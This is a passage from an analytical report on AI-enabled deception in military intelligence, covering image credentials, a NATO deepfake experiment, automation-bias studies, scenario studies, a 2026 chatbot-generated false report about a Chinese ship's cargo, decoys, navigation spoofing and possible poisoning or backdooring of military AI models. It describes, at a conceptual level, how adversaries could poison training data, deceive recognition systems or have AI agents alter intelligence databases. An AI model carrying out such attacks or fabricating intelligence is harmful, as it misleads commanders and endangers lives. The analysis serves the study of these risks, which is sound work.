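Genuine images can also lose the metadata that records their source. A screenshot copies only the visible picture, and some websites and messaging services remove metadata from uploads. An analyst then has to decide what a missing credential means, which depends on how many genuine images have one.

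Suppose again that 1% of images are fake, and that no fake has a valid credential. An image without a credential then has a 1.4% chance of being fake if 30% of genuine images have credentials, and about a 17% chance if 95% do. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of fakery until nearly all of a staff's suppliers use credentials and the staff's own software preserves them.

Tracing images to their source is difficult for an alliance. NGA (2025) lists intelligence partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, and one of its shared databases holds 1.4 million images from commercial firms including Capella, ICEYE and BlackSky. Of the four countries whose agencies wrote the 2025 guidance, only the United States and Britain belong to NATO. If one ally's software removes a credential, or does not recognise the authority that issued it, the next headquarters receives a genuine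 picture that looks no better documented than a fake. An ally may also remove a credential on purpose, because the name of a satellite and the exact time of its pass could reveal a secret source.

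## Experiments and scenario exercises with officers and officials

When a detector flags a video as fake, or a valid signature shows that nobody has altered a satellite picture, an officer still has to decide how much weight to give the result. Researchers have studied these decisions far less than they have studied the software. One NATO experiment dealt directly with fabricated content, but the only first-hand account of it comes from a company that sells detection software. Controlled experiments on trust in AI advice are better documented, but they were designed to study ordinary mistakes rather than enemy deception.

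### NATO's experiment with a fabricated video

In late 2025, NATO's Allied Command Transformation and the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, examined how fabricated content affects officers who plan military operations. Reality Defender, which makes detection software, supplied the fabricated material. In *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, Rauschenbach, the company's head of public-sector business, describes the participants as experienced planners working on a scenario in a fictional region.

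The planners had access to trusted analytical tools and detailed, verified reports, which indicated no imminent threat. They also received what the company calls "Bad AI", meaning hostile analytical tools and fabricated media, including a news video. According to Rauschenbach, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports and ordered military action because of this one video.

If the account is right, protecting the intelligence itself may not be enough, because the planners received accurate reports and were not persuaded by them. But Rauschenbach does not say how many people took part, what share of them ordered action, or what action they ordered. The account includes no data and mentions no control group of planners who worked through the same scenario without the video.

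A control group matters here because people in a military exercise generally expect something to happen, and some might have ordered action on the accurate reports alone. Rauschenbach blames the combination of fabricated media and time pressure, but the organisers would have needed to give some teams more time to separate the two. The hostile analytical tools are another possible cause. A false written report might have worked as well as the video, in which case the problem would be trust in unverified sources generally.

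A better test need not be large if the effect is as strong as the company suggests. Ten teams could receive the same accurate reports, with five chosen at random to see the video as well. If all five of those teams ordered action and none of the others did, the probability of that split by chance alone would be 1 in 252. Without the comparison group, a test with so few teams would show very little. If three out of five teams ordered action after seeing the video, the true rate among similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

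An order to act also does not prove that the planners believed the video. Suppose that being caught unprepared by a real attack is 10 times as bad as deploying needlessly. Deploying is then better if the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 11. A planner who thought the video was probably fake might still have sent troops as a precaution. Asking each planner to estimate the chance of an attack before and after seeing the video would have shown whether it changed their beliefs or only made them cautious.

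Rauschenbach concludes that the armed forces urgently need automated detection at every level of command. The account describes no test of whether a detector's warning would have changed the order, and detectors often fail on the newest fakes. The planners already had accurate reports that contradicted the video, so requiring staff to explain the contradiction before acting might have helped just as much. Rauschenbach also says the result was "not a failure of training", but the account does not compare planners with different training.

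NATO does not appear to have published its own results from the experiment, which was part of the Innovation Continuum, an annual series of events at which the alliance tries out new technology. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025), a notice about the closing event in Istanbul that October, describes work on secure communications, drones and sea mines but does not mention fabricated video. NATO does publish accounts of some comparable work. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a war game held that November to see whether people and AI could work together in such games.

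The Biometric Update article about the deepfake experiment relies entirely on the company's post, so the two count as one source. The article also claims that experienced planners are no better than anyone else at recognising fakes, but the post does not support this because it mentions no comparison with civilians.

A policy brief from the Washington research institute FDD (2026) describes an exercise at the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre that also used fabricated content. Ukrainian specialists, playing the attackers, cut a fictional state's power, caused floods and brought down its banking system, while AI-generated social media posts urged its people to lose faith in their government. The NATO teams successfully defended infrastructure in two of the three scenarios. Because the posts accompanied other attacks, the result cannot show how much harm the posts did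 on their own.

### Trusting the software too much

Experiments on automation bias measure people's trust in a machine more carefully. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when an officer orders a strike on a decoy that the software has labelled a launcher. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the software raised no alarm, which is the error an enemy relies on when hiding a launcher from the software.

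Both kinds can happen in any automated system. In 2003, faults in the tracking and identification software of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) note in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that human mistakes also contributed, and that the crews' established practice was to use the automated settings by default.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as highly competent to some participants and as less competent to others. This description, the difficulty of the task and participants' general trust in AI all affected how much they relied on the advice.

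The main finding was that people with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to use the algorithm's advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand a subject. By September 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's staff had used GenAI.mil, and many of them probably know just enough about AI to be in the group most likely to trust it too much.

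Kahn and colleagues later ran the same experiment with cadets at West Point. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes. Each cadet tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. A cadet who abandoned a correct answer because of bad advice, for example, relied on it too much. The comparison shows whether people treat advice from a machine differently from the same advice from a person.

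The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and their reliance on the software better matched its abilities. The researchers had reasons to expect either more or less misplaced trust from the cadets. Officers might defer to software because battles move quickly, because they know their own limits, or because they lack technical knowledge. But West Point teaches its students about AI and prepares them for life-or-death decisions, which could make them more careful about when to trust it.

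Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently. If cadets do differ, as this result suggests, their earlier, larger survey may overstate how readily officers accept a machine's mistakes.

The cadet study also has weaknesses. The cadets volunteered, and a 12-minute survey for a few bonus marks is very unlike a command post under fire. The public answered at least 22 months before the cadets, since Horowitz and Kahn had finished their paper by June 2023. Chatbots became much more common in between, so some of the difference between the groups may reflect the date rather than military training. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

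The sample is also fairly small. As a rough guide, if half of each group received advice from the algorithm and each person gave one right-or-wrong answer, the measured difference between cadets and the public could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Several answers from each person would reduce this uncertainty, but the study would still detect large differences more reliably than small ones.

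More accurate software will not necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People have little reason to keep checking software that rarely makes mistakes. An enemy could exploit this by leaving a recognition system alone for months and deceiving it only when the battle begins.

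### Trusting the software too little

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it is more reliable than their own judgement. In 1988 the U.S. warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

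An enemy can benefit from this kind of distrust without deceiving the software. In a hypothetical example, a staff must decide whether to follow a recognition system or rely on its own analysts. The analysts are right 75% of the time, whether or not the enemy is deceiving the software.

| The staff's choice | Correct when the software is not deceived | Correct when the software is deceived |
|---|---|---|
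| Follow the software | 90% | 50% |
| Rely on analysts | 75% | 75% |

If the enemy deceives the software in 10% of cases, a staff that always follows it is right 86% of the time. The staff should switch to its analysts only if deception affects more than 37.5% of cases. But suppose the enemy lets the staff discover a few obvious fakes and spreads a rumour that it has poisoned the training data. If the staff then believes that half of all cases involve deception, it will switch to its analysts, and its accuracy will fall from 86% to 75%.

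Misplaced confidence does less harm in this example. If the enemy actually deceives the software in half of all cases and the staff still follows it, the staff is right 70% of the time instead of 75%. Other numbers could reverse the comparison. In either case, the staff needs an estimate of how often the software is wrong under attack, which general advice to be more sceptical does not provide.

Governments have paid more attention to excessive trust in AI than to excessive distrust. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a U.S.-led declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias, and a draft text from UN talks on autonomous weapons also calls for states to guard against it. Kahn and colleagues suggest this is partly because people tend to blame someone less for harm caused by inaction than for the same harm caused by action. An officer who ignores a correct warning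 may therefore face less criticism than one who acts on a false one.

Training would ideally teach officers when to trust the software and when to doubt it. The Atlantic Council recommends exercises with ambiguous data, damaged sensors and manipulated inputs, so that troops learn to question AI without slowing down too much. To reduce misplaced doubt as well as misplaced trust, the exercises would also need cases in which the software is right and the officers' first impression is wrong.

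### How the scenario studies worked

Experiments with planners and cadets deal with single decisions. Two larger studies used scenarios, detailed fictional accounts of possible events, to consider how attacks on AI could affect relations between states.

In some scenario studies, officials act out their decisions. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, gathered 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members facing a crisis involving AI. Such an exercise can reveal, for example, that two ministries each expect the other to respond or that nobody knows whom to call, but it includes too few people to establish how governments usually behave.

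For her March 2026 Atlantic Council study, funded by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Dominika Kunertova reviewed published material and interviewed experts, then tested the resulting assumptions at a closed workshop in Washington. The participants were policy experts and scholars, who could speak freely because their comments would not be attributed to them. Kunertova then developed scenarios of how military AI might evolve over about a decade. The study does not give the number of participants or show how they voted.

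The experts considered people to be the most vulnerable part of military AI, because they fall for tricks, have biases and lose skills that they delegate to machines. They ranked data and algorithms next and computing hardware last. They expected an enemy to blind sensors, feed the software misinformation, cut undersea cables or spy on the companies that supply the AI. The study does not estimate how often any of these methods would work.

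Workshop participants also discussed a scenario in which many AI-controlled drones launched a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region. They compared seven responses, from diplomacy to a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They preferred to start with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and agreed that a nuclear explosion over NATO territory would be unacceptable. In their view, the choice of target, the damage and the casualties mattered far more than whether the attacker had used AI.

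This finding does not show what would happen if someone deceived NATO's own AI. Unlike everyone in the drone scenario, a staff whose recognition software has stopped finding launchers may not know that an attack is under way.

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) used five scenarios to examine how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. RAND Europe produced the study for the British foreign ministry and published it on 29 September. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a companion study on command and control, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict.

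### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Both studies warn that people may be unable to tell whether an AI system has malfunctioned or been attacked. The Atlantic Council adds that complicated systems sometimes fail because their parts interact unexpectedly, which makes foreign interference harder to detect. A commander may then misjudge another state's intentions.

Suppose that a system for tracking enemy launchers suddenly loses coverage of one stretch of border. An attack on the system would cause this 90% of the time, and in any given hour without an attack, an ordinary fault has a 5% chance of producing the same failure. In peacetime, a commander who puts the chance of an attack in that hour at 1% should raise it to about 15% after the failure, so a fault is still the more likely cause. In a crisis, a commander who starts at 30% should raise it to 89%.

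That reasoning is sound only if the assumed fault rate is right. A crisis may also bring smoke, camouflage and troop movements that the software never encountered in training, so accidental failures may become more common just when suspicion is highest. If the true fault rate is then 45%, the chance of an attack is 46%. A commander who still assumes the peacetime rate will put the chance at 89%, and may conclude that the enemy has blinded the system to prepare an invasion.

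A staff that has seen many harmless faults may make the opposite mistake, treating a real attack as another fault and waiting for technicians while enemy forces move. Uncertainty about the other side's machines causes similar problems. A state whose drones cross a border could blame a software malfunction, and the Atlantic Council advises NATO not to move its red lines in response to such claims.

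Defenders can detect an attack without knowing who carried it out. RAND Europe points out that the necessary technology is spreading to non-state groups, which adds suspects. If a criminal group altered a model that a government expected a hostile state to attack, the government could easily blame the state.

The danger is greatest where conventional and nuclear forces share communications. An attacker trying only to disrupt the tracking of tanks might damage a system that also carries nuclear warnings or orders. The victim could then mistake a limited attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. RAND Europe lists this kind of accident among the main risks.

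Poisoned data could also do more damage than the attacker intended. Bresnick and Probasco write that an armed force may want only to fool an opponent's targeting system, but that the poisoned data could cause economic losses, harm civilians and potentially escalate the conflict. A government that also found faults in its civilian systems might reasonably suspect a much broader attack.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty can have a calming effect instead. The Atlantic Council cites research in which cyberattacks restrained escalation and even helped end crises. It also cites a war-game study that found attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. A leader who wants to avoid a war can choose to call an attack a malfunction, but loses this option if the public already believes there was an attack or if commanders think they will lose their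 forces by waiting.

The outcome therefore depends partly on how quickly the victim can find the cause. For example, quick checks exposed the false alarm of November 1979. RAND Europe recommends fallback systems and reviews after serious incidents, and the Atlantic Council recommends continuous checks for deception and malfunction. A backup that does not share data or software with the failed system would give a commander time to investigate before deciding whether to respond.

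### Conceivable and likely events

Scenario studies can show that a series of events makes sense, but not how often it would happen. For an AI failure to cause a war, it might have to occur during a crisis, look like an attack, lead the victim to blame a particular state, provoke retaliation, and then provoke a further response. If each of these five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole series would have about a 3% chance. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has the records needed to measure the real ones. Adding details to a scenario usually makes it more convincing, even though each detail makes that exact course of events less likely.

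RAND Europe says it chose its five scenarios to illustrate the breadth of possible effects, whereas the Atlantic Council ranks its futures by likelihood. The Council considers "guarded opportunism", in which AI gives armed forces real advantages without making their opponents feel more threatened, the most plausible. It considers "brave new world", in which opponents do feel more threatened and some develop nuclear weapons to disable AI, less likely but more dangerous. In "minority report", exaggerated claims about AI create fear and an arms race even though the technology brings no decisive advantage. The ranking is a judgement without numerical probabilities, so later events could not easily prove it wrong.

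Neither study could observe a real crisis of this kind, but an experiment could test part of their shared argument. Researchers could show several military staffs the same AI failure, caused by an attack in half the cases and by a fault in the rest, and vary the political tension in the scenario. This would show how often staffs identify the cause correctly and whether tension makes them more likely to blame an enemy.

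### Where the two studies disagree

The Atlantic Council sees AI's weaknesses as largely the same kind of problem as existing cyber risks. In the future it considers most plausible, it expects good computer security and reliable power supplies to keep those weaknesses manageable. RAND Europe wants governments to treat attacks on AI as a threat to strategic stability, not just a technical problem for cybersecurity staff.

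These positions are closer than they sound, because a familiar weakness can still have new political effects. But computer security does not stop an enemy from painting a launcher, parking a decoy or blinding a camera, and the Atlantic Council's own experts list blinded sensors among likely attacks. These methods may be old, but they belong more to camouflage and electronic warfare than to cybersecurity. Comparing AI only with existing cyber risks therefore makes the problem look easier to contain than it is.

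RAND Europe also finds that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first, and that doubts about the software could make British defence less credible to allies and opponents. The Atlantic Council thinks using AI in an attack does not by itself make nuclear war more likely. The two findings on nuclear risk are compatible because the Atlantic Council asked whether a state would deliberately use a nuclear weapon against AI, while RAND Europe looked at accidental damage to nuclear communications.

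Their advice conflicts more directly on secrecy. RAND Europe recommends clear red lines and channels of communication with opponents to reduce misunderstandings. The Atlantic Council wants NATO to agree on its thresholds internally but leave opponents unsure of them, and to keep the workings of its most sensitive AI secret. Opponents who are unsure of the thresholds may stay well short of them, but if they don't know what a system is connected to, they could disrupt nuclear communications by mistake.

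The Atlantic Council also recommends that governments authorise commanders in advance to respond when time is short, so that NATO is not paralysed. This would help against a real attack by fast-moving drones, but if the apparent attack were a malfunction, commanders might respond before anyone discovered the fault.

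## Cases from recent wars and operations

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, U.S. forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident in September in a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It is the clearest public example of AI misleading a military staff, although nobody has reported that an enemy caused the error. Deliberate deception of sensors is easier to document in Ukraine, where much of it relies on older methods such as decoys and false radio calls.

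### The Chinese ship

The case began with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to Ynetnews's detailed summary of CNN's article. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

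Commanders treated the report as accurate. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, found the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding.

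| Step | What happened | Whether a check worked |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | The analyst passed the error on |
| Writing | AI put the claim into the standard report format | The format made the claim look like ordinary intelligence |
| Circulation | The report went out across the military | Any check at this stage failed |
| Planning | Commanders prepared a boarding and aircraft took off | Commanders at first accepted the report |
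| Final review | Officials examined the underlying intelligence | They found the error and stopped the operation |

The second step may have done as much harm as the first. The officials discovered only on closer inspection that the analyst had used AI, so the report probably didn't make this obvious. Commanders can't allow for automation bias, their own or the analyst's, if they don't know that a machine reached a conclusion. If the report had marked which statements came from a chatbot, they would have known what to check first.

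The final review caught the error, but none of the accounts explains why the review took place. The military would probably catch a similar error again if it always re-examines the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, but it might not if this review happened only because one official was suspicious.

The claim also needed unusually strong evidence because so few ships carry nuclear-weapon components. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the ships that analysts examine does, and that a chatbot recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The chance that a flagged ship really has such a cargo is

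(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how a chatbot that is right 99% of the time could still be wrong about most of the ships it flags.

Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that the ship's name, the exact date and the AI model are not public. CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

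CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented an item, or it may have misidentified an ordinary industrial part as a nuclear one. Comparing the report with the manifest would reveal an invented item, but recognising a harmless part might take an expert in nuclear equipment. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the analyst did not detect the error, while TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear whether the analyst did and adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through.

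CNN's four sources are anonymous. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and U.S. Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All these articles retell CNN's story, so their agreement is circular reporting and does not confirm it. The four sources may also have learned some details from one another or from the same internal account.

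One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". A boarding did risk war, but it might also have ended in a diplomatic protest. Perfil points out that there is too little public evidence to tell whether the two countries would have fought.

No account mentions enemy deception, but an enemy could exploit the same weakness by altering a shipping document or posting a false claim about a cargo where a chatbot would find it. If the chatbot then combined the false information with genuine signals intelligence, readers might assume that secret evidence supported all of it.

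### The senators' letter and the Minab strike

Within days of CNN's article, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship case and a U.S. air strike on Minab in Iran. Their letter cites public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data before the strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

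The strike hit a school in February and killed nearly 200 children and adults, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The agency also cites earlier CNN reporting that U.S. commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that an investigation's early findings suggested the target list had been prepared using old information.

If that reporting is right, someone had already raised the problem at Minab and commanders went ahead with the strike, whereas in the ship case a closer look exposed the error in time. Better detection of false or outdated data would not have helped at Minab unless the warning could also stop the strike. AI's role is also unclear from the reports, because a person working from the same old map could have chosen the same target.

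### The NORAD alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, a recorded attack scenario set off a false alarm at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for air and missile attacks on the United States and Canada, and U.S. aircraft took off in response. According to a U.S. diplomatic account from the time, cited by Eurasia Review, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status.

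The attack existed only in NORAD's computers, so officers could compare the warning with data directly from early-warning satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The officials in the ship case had no similar check because satellites can't see into a ship's hold. Those who stopped the boarding had to review the intelligence the chatbot had used and judge whether it supported the conclusion.

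The errors also had different causes. In 1979 the warning system treated exercise data as real. In 2026, as far as is known, the intelligence about the manifest was genuine and the chatbot misinterpreted it. A permanent exercise label on the recorded scenario might have prevented the 1979 error, but even a perfect record of the manifest's origin would not have prevented the 2026 one.

An exercise can also mislead an opponent even if no data leaks from it. Eurasia Review gives the example of Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983. Soviet forces responded with unusual preparations. U.S. intelligence later judged that some Soviet leaders may have seen the exercise as cover for a real attack, but was unsure of the extent of this fear.

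Armed forces now use AI in writing and running exercises. In October 2026 NATO finished STEADFAST DUEL, a simulated defence of the alliance with about 8,000 participants from all 32 member states. The U.S. Army separately tested AI planning tools with British and Polish partners. Neither announcement reported that AI had let exercise data escape. Eurasia Review recommends testing for such escapes, for instance by removing the label from an exercise report or replaying an old briefing, then recording how far it spreads and who stops it. Such a test could show how often the checks work, which can't be determined from one alarm in 1979.

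### Decoys and false radio calls in Ukraine

On the night of 5 January 2025, a man in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk made a fake radio call. As he later described in War on the Rocks, his side did not know who held a trench that its soldiers were due to occupy the next day. He pretended to be in the trench and called for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench.

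The author concludes that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the soldiers to check it. Coincidence is possible but fairly unlikely. If soldiers left the bunker about once an hour for other reasons, they would appear in any given two-minute period only about 3% of the time. The Russians may not have believed the call, since it was sensible to check even a doubtful report, but by checking it they revealed that they held the trench.

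This is a human reaction to a false message, and the author does not claim more. He founded a company, Fog Defence, that develops decoys to imitate military signals, so he has a commercial interest in showing that deception works. But he writes that the effect of deception on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he observed. Outsiders cannot see how the Russian software classifies a target, and some targeting does not use such software. He expects any decoy that fools a classifier to work only briefly, because the enemy will retrain the classifier on confirmed fakes.

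Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya decoy drones, made of foam and wood, with armed ones. Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source and makes the small drone look like an armed Shahed. According to media reports, decoys have made up half of some swarms. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

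If half the drones are decoys and the defender cannot tell them apart, it must shoot down two drones on average to stop one armed drone. That costs $1 million with missiles at $500,000 each, or $5,000 with Ukraine's Sting interceptor drones at $2,500 each. These figures assume that every shot hits, so the true costs are higher, but cheap interceptors can remove most of a decoy's financial advantage. Decoys would still take up the crews' time and could help armed drones get through.

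Ground decoys often cost more than the weapons they attract. An inflatable armoured vehicle costs between $10,000 and $100,000, while a Ukrainian commander puts the price of a mass-produced attack drone at $400, excluding explosives and special sensors. At that price, even the cheapest inflatable would have to draw 25 drones to recover its cost. It could still be worthwhile if it saved a real tank or drew attention away from an advance. The author knows of no documented use of disposable radio decoys cheap enough to compete with these drones.

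Ukraine's Third Army Corps credits deception for its recapture of the settlement of Nove in Operation Vivaldi in September 2026. A special unit used false signals and misleading stories to give the Russians a wrong picture of the battlefield. But the corps also struck Russian electronic-warfare systems and drone crews, and says its jamming and direction-finding equipment helped disrupt or suppress about 20,000 drones. Since this all happened in one operation, nobody can tell how much the deception contributed, and the commanders who planned it have an obvious reason to give it credit.

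### False navigation signals

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several satellites:

distance = speed of light × travel time

A spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals strong enough for the receiver to follow instead of the genuine ones. If an imitation signal appears to arrive one-millionth of a second late, the receiver overestimates its distance from the satellite by 300 m. The spoofer can make the receiver calculate a believable but false position by adjusting several signals together.

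Jamming is simpler than spoofing and drowns out real signals with noise. A jammed receiver often stops giving a position, which an operator can notice, but a spoofed receiver may appear to work normally.

Daniel Patt of the U.S.-based Hudson Institute wrote in a statement to Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare, the rate was 6%. At those rates, Ukraine would have needed an average of about 17 shells for each hit instead of one or two.

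This effect is much larger than most attacks on AI developed in laboratories have achieved outdoors, and it required no attack on AI. But the figure measures how often shells hit their targets, not how often intelligence reports were wrong. A drone that also compares its camera picture with a stored map can detect a false position, while a shell in flight has little time to recover. The Ukrainian air force also counts Russian drones that vanish from radar without being shot down, but that total may include jammed drones, spoofed drones and decoys that ran out of fuel.

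### False ship positions and satellite images

Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. Receivers generally accept these messages without proof of who sent them, and public websites plot them on maps. Someone can therefore create a false track for a ship without going near it, either by transmitting fake messages or by adding them to the data that a website collects.

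In June 2021 ship-tracking websites showed the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* sailing from Odesa towards Sevastopol, Russia's main naval base in occupied Crimea. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. The webcam footage proved the tracks false but did not show who had made them. Within a week *Defender* did sail past Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots. An analyst could not safely have dismissed the earlier tracks just because such a voyage seemed unlikely.

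The false tracks could mislead the public, but the British and Dutch navies knew where their own ships were, and Russia could look for the ships with its own radar. The tracks would have been more dangerous to a staff or software system that relied mainly on public data.

In September 2026, according to Schuler, the AI company Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who was using its Claude models to help write a program that could identify and track U.S. naval forces from public information. The collected material included ship and aircraft transponder identifiers and queries for commercial satellite images. Schuler does not report that anyone tried to deceive the program, but false AIS messages could have made its tracking of the fleet less accurate. They could also have endangered civilian ships that use AIS to avoid collisions.

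Fabricated satellite images from the 2026 Iran war were also mainly public disinformation. Chopra described a wartime fake that journalists exposed by finding an invisible watermark in it, but its exposure does not show that any military staff acted on the image. A staff with its own satellites can check an image by photographing the site again. A staff that depends on commercial images, or must decide before the next satellite passes, has less protection.

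A fake aimed at the public can still reach military staff. The chatbot in the ship case drew on open sources, and an analyst might not notice if one of those sources repeated a claim that began with a fabricated picture. But a picture with millions of views may never have influenced a military decision, so view counts are a poor measure of a fake's effect on intelligence.

### Admiral Bradley's warning

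In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of U.S. Special Operations Command, warned that AI-enabled deception threatened future operations and made a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Defense One). According to a summary by the news agency RBC-Ukraine, Bradley said that the struggle over information now involves verifying data as well as collecting it. He also said that people had played AI pranks on his staff.

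Bradley's greatest concern about military systems was that autonomous enemy AI agents might one day get into intelligence databases and quietly change the information there. Such changes would be harder to discover than a fake video, because an analyst who checked a report against an altered database would find that the two agreed.

Bradley is an important witness because he can see classified reports that outsiders cannot. But the public accounts leave out how many attempts there were, who was behind the pranks, and whether anyone on his staff believed them. The attack on databases is a forecast. Bradley also described AI's benefits, saying that analytical models, good intelligence and cyber support helped rescue the pilot of a downed F-15 in April.

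His warning appeared four weeks before CNN reported on the Chinese ship, though that incident had happened in the spring. The analyst involved worked for Special Operations Command, which Bradley leads. Neither Tucker nor CNN's reporters appear to have connected the warning to the ship case. The case does not confirm the warning about enemies, because the false conclusion came from a tool that the command's own analyst had chosen to use.

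### Has an enemy poisoned a military AI in use?

None of these cases involved an enemy corrupting a military model's training data, and the research agencies that study such attacks have not publicly confirmed one. In 2025 DARPA said attacks on AI had not been practically demonstrated in operational settings. Reese and colleagues, in their 2026 report on IARPA's backdoor programme, wrote that nobody was currently seeing hidden triggers used outside the laboratory.

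This silence is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. For the public to learn of one, someone must notice that the model is failing, recognise the failure as an attack, and then reveal it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 20%, 50% and 10%. The chance that the public hears about any one attack is

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01

Someone who initially saw a 30% chance that an enemy had carried out one such attack should still put it at almost 30% after hearing nothing. If each step instead had a 90% chance, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 10%. If each attack had a 1% chance of being disclosed, there would be a 60% chance that the public would hear about none of 50 separate attacks. All these figures are hypothetical and are not evidence that an attack has taken place.

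Some evidence suggests that the first step is a problem. In October 2026 the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach staff the Pentagon's guidelines, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

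Even in a well-monitored system, a failure caused by tampering may look like an ordinary mistake. An investigator would need the training data, the old versions of the model and a way to connect any tampering to a particular enemy. A supplier may not have kept all the data and old versions, or may not want to reveal that an intruder got in.

Both sides also have reasons to keep a confirmed attack secret. The attacker would want to use the method again, and the victim would not want to reveal which attack worked, how it discovered the attack, or whether other systems had the same weakness. Staff on the Chinese ship operation knew about a serious error before the boarding could begin, but the public learned of it only months later, from anonymous sources. That error apparently involved no enemy, so a successful enemy attack might stay secret for longer.

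According to Report, the senators asked for the inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the two cases in their letter and to any similar cases that are not yet public. This access could overcome official secrecy, but it would not reveal an attack that nobody in the armed forces had noticed.
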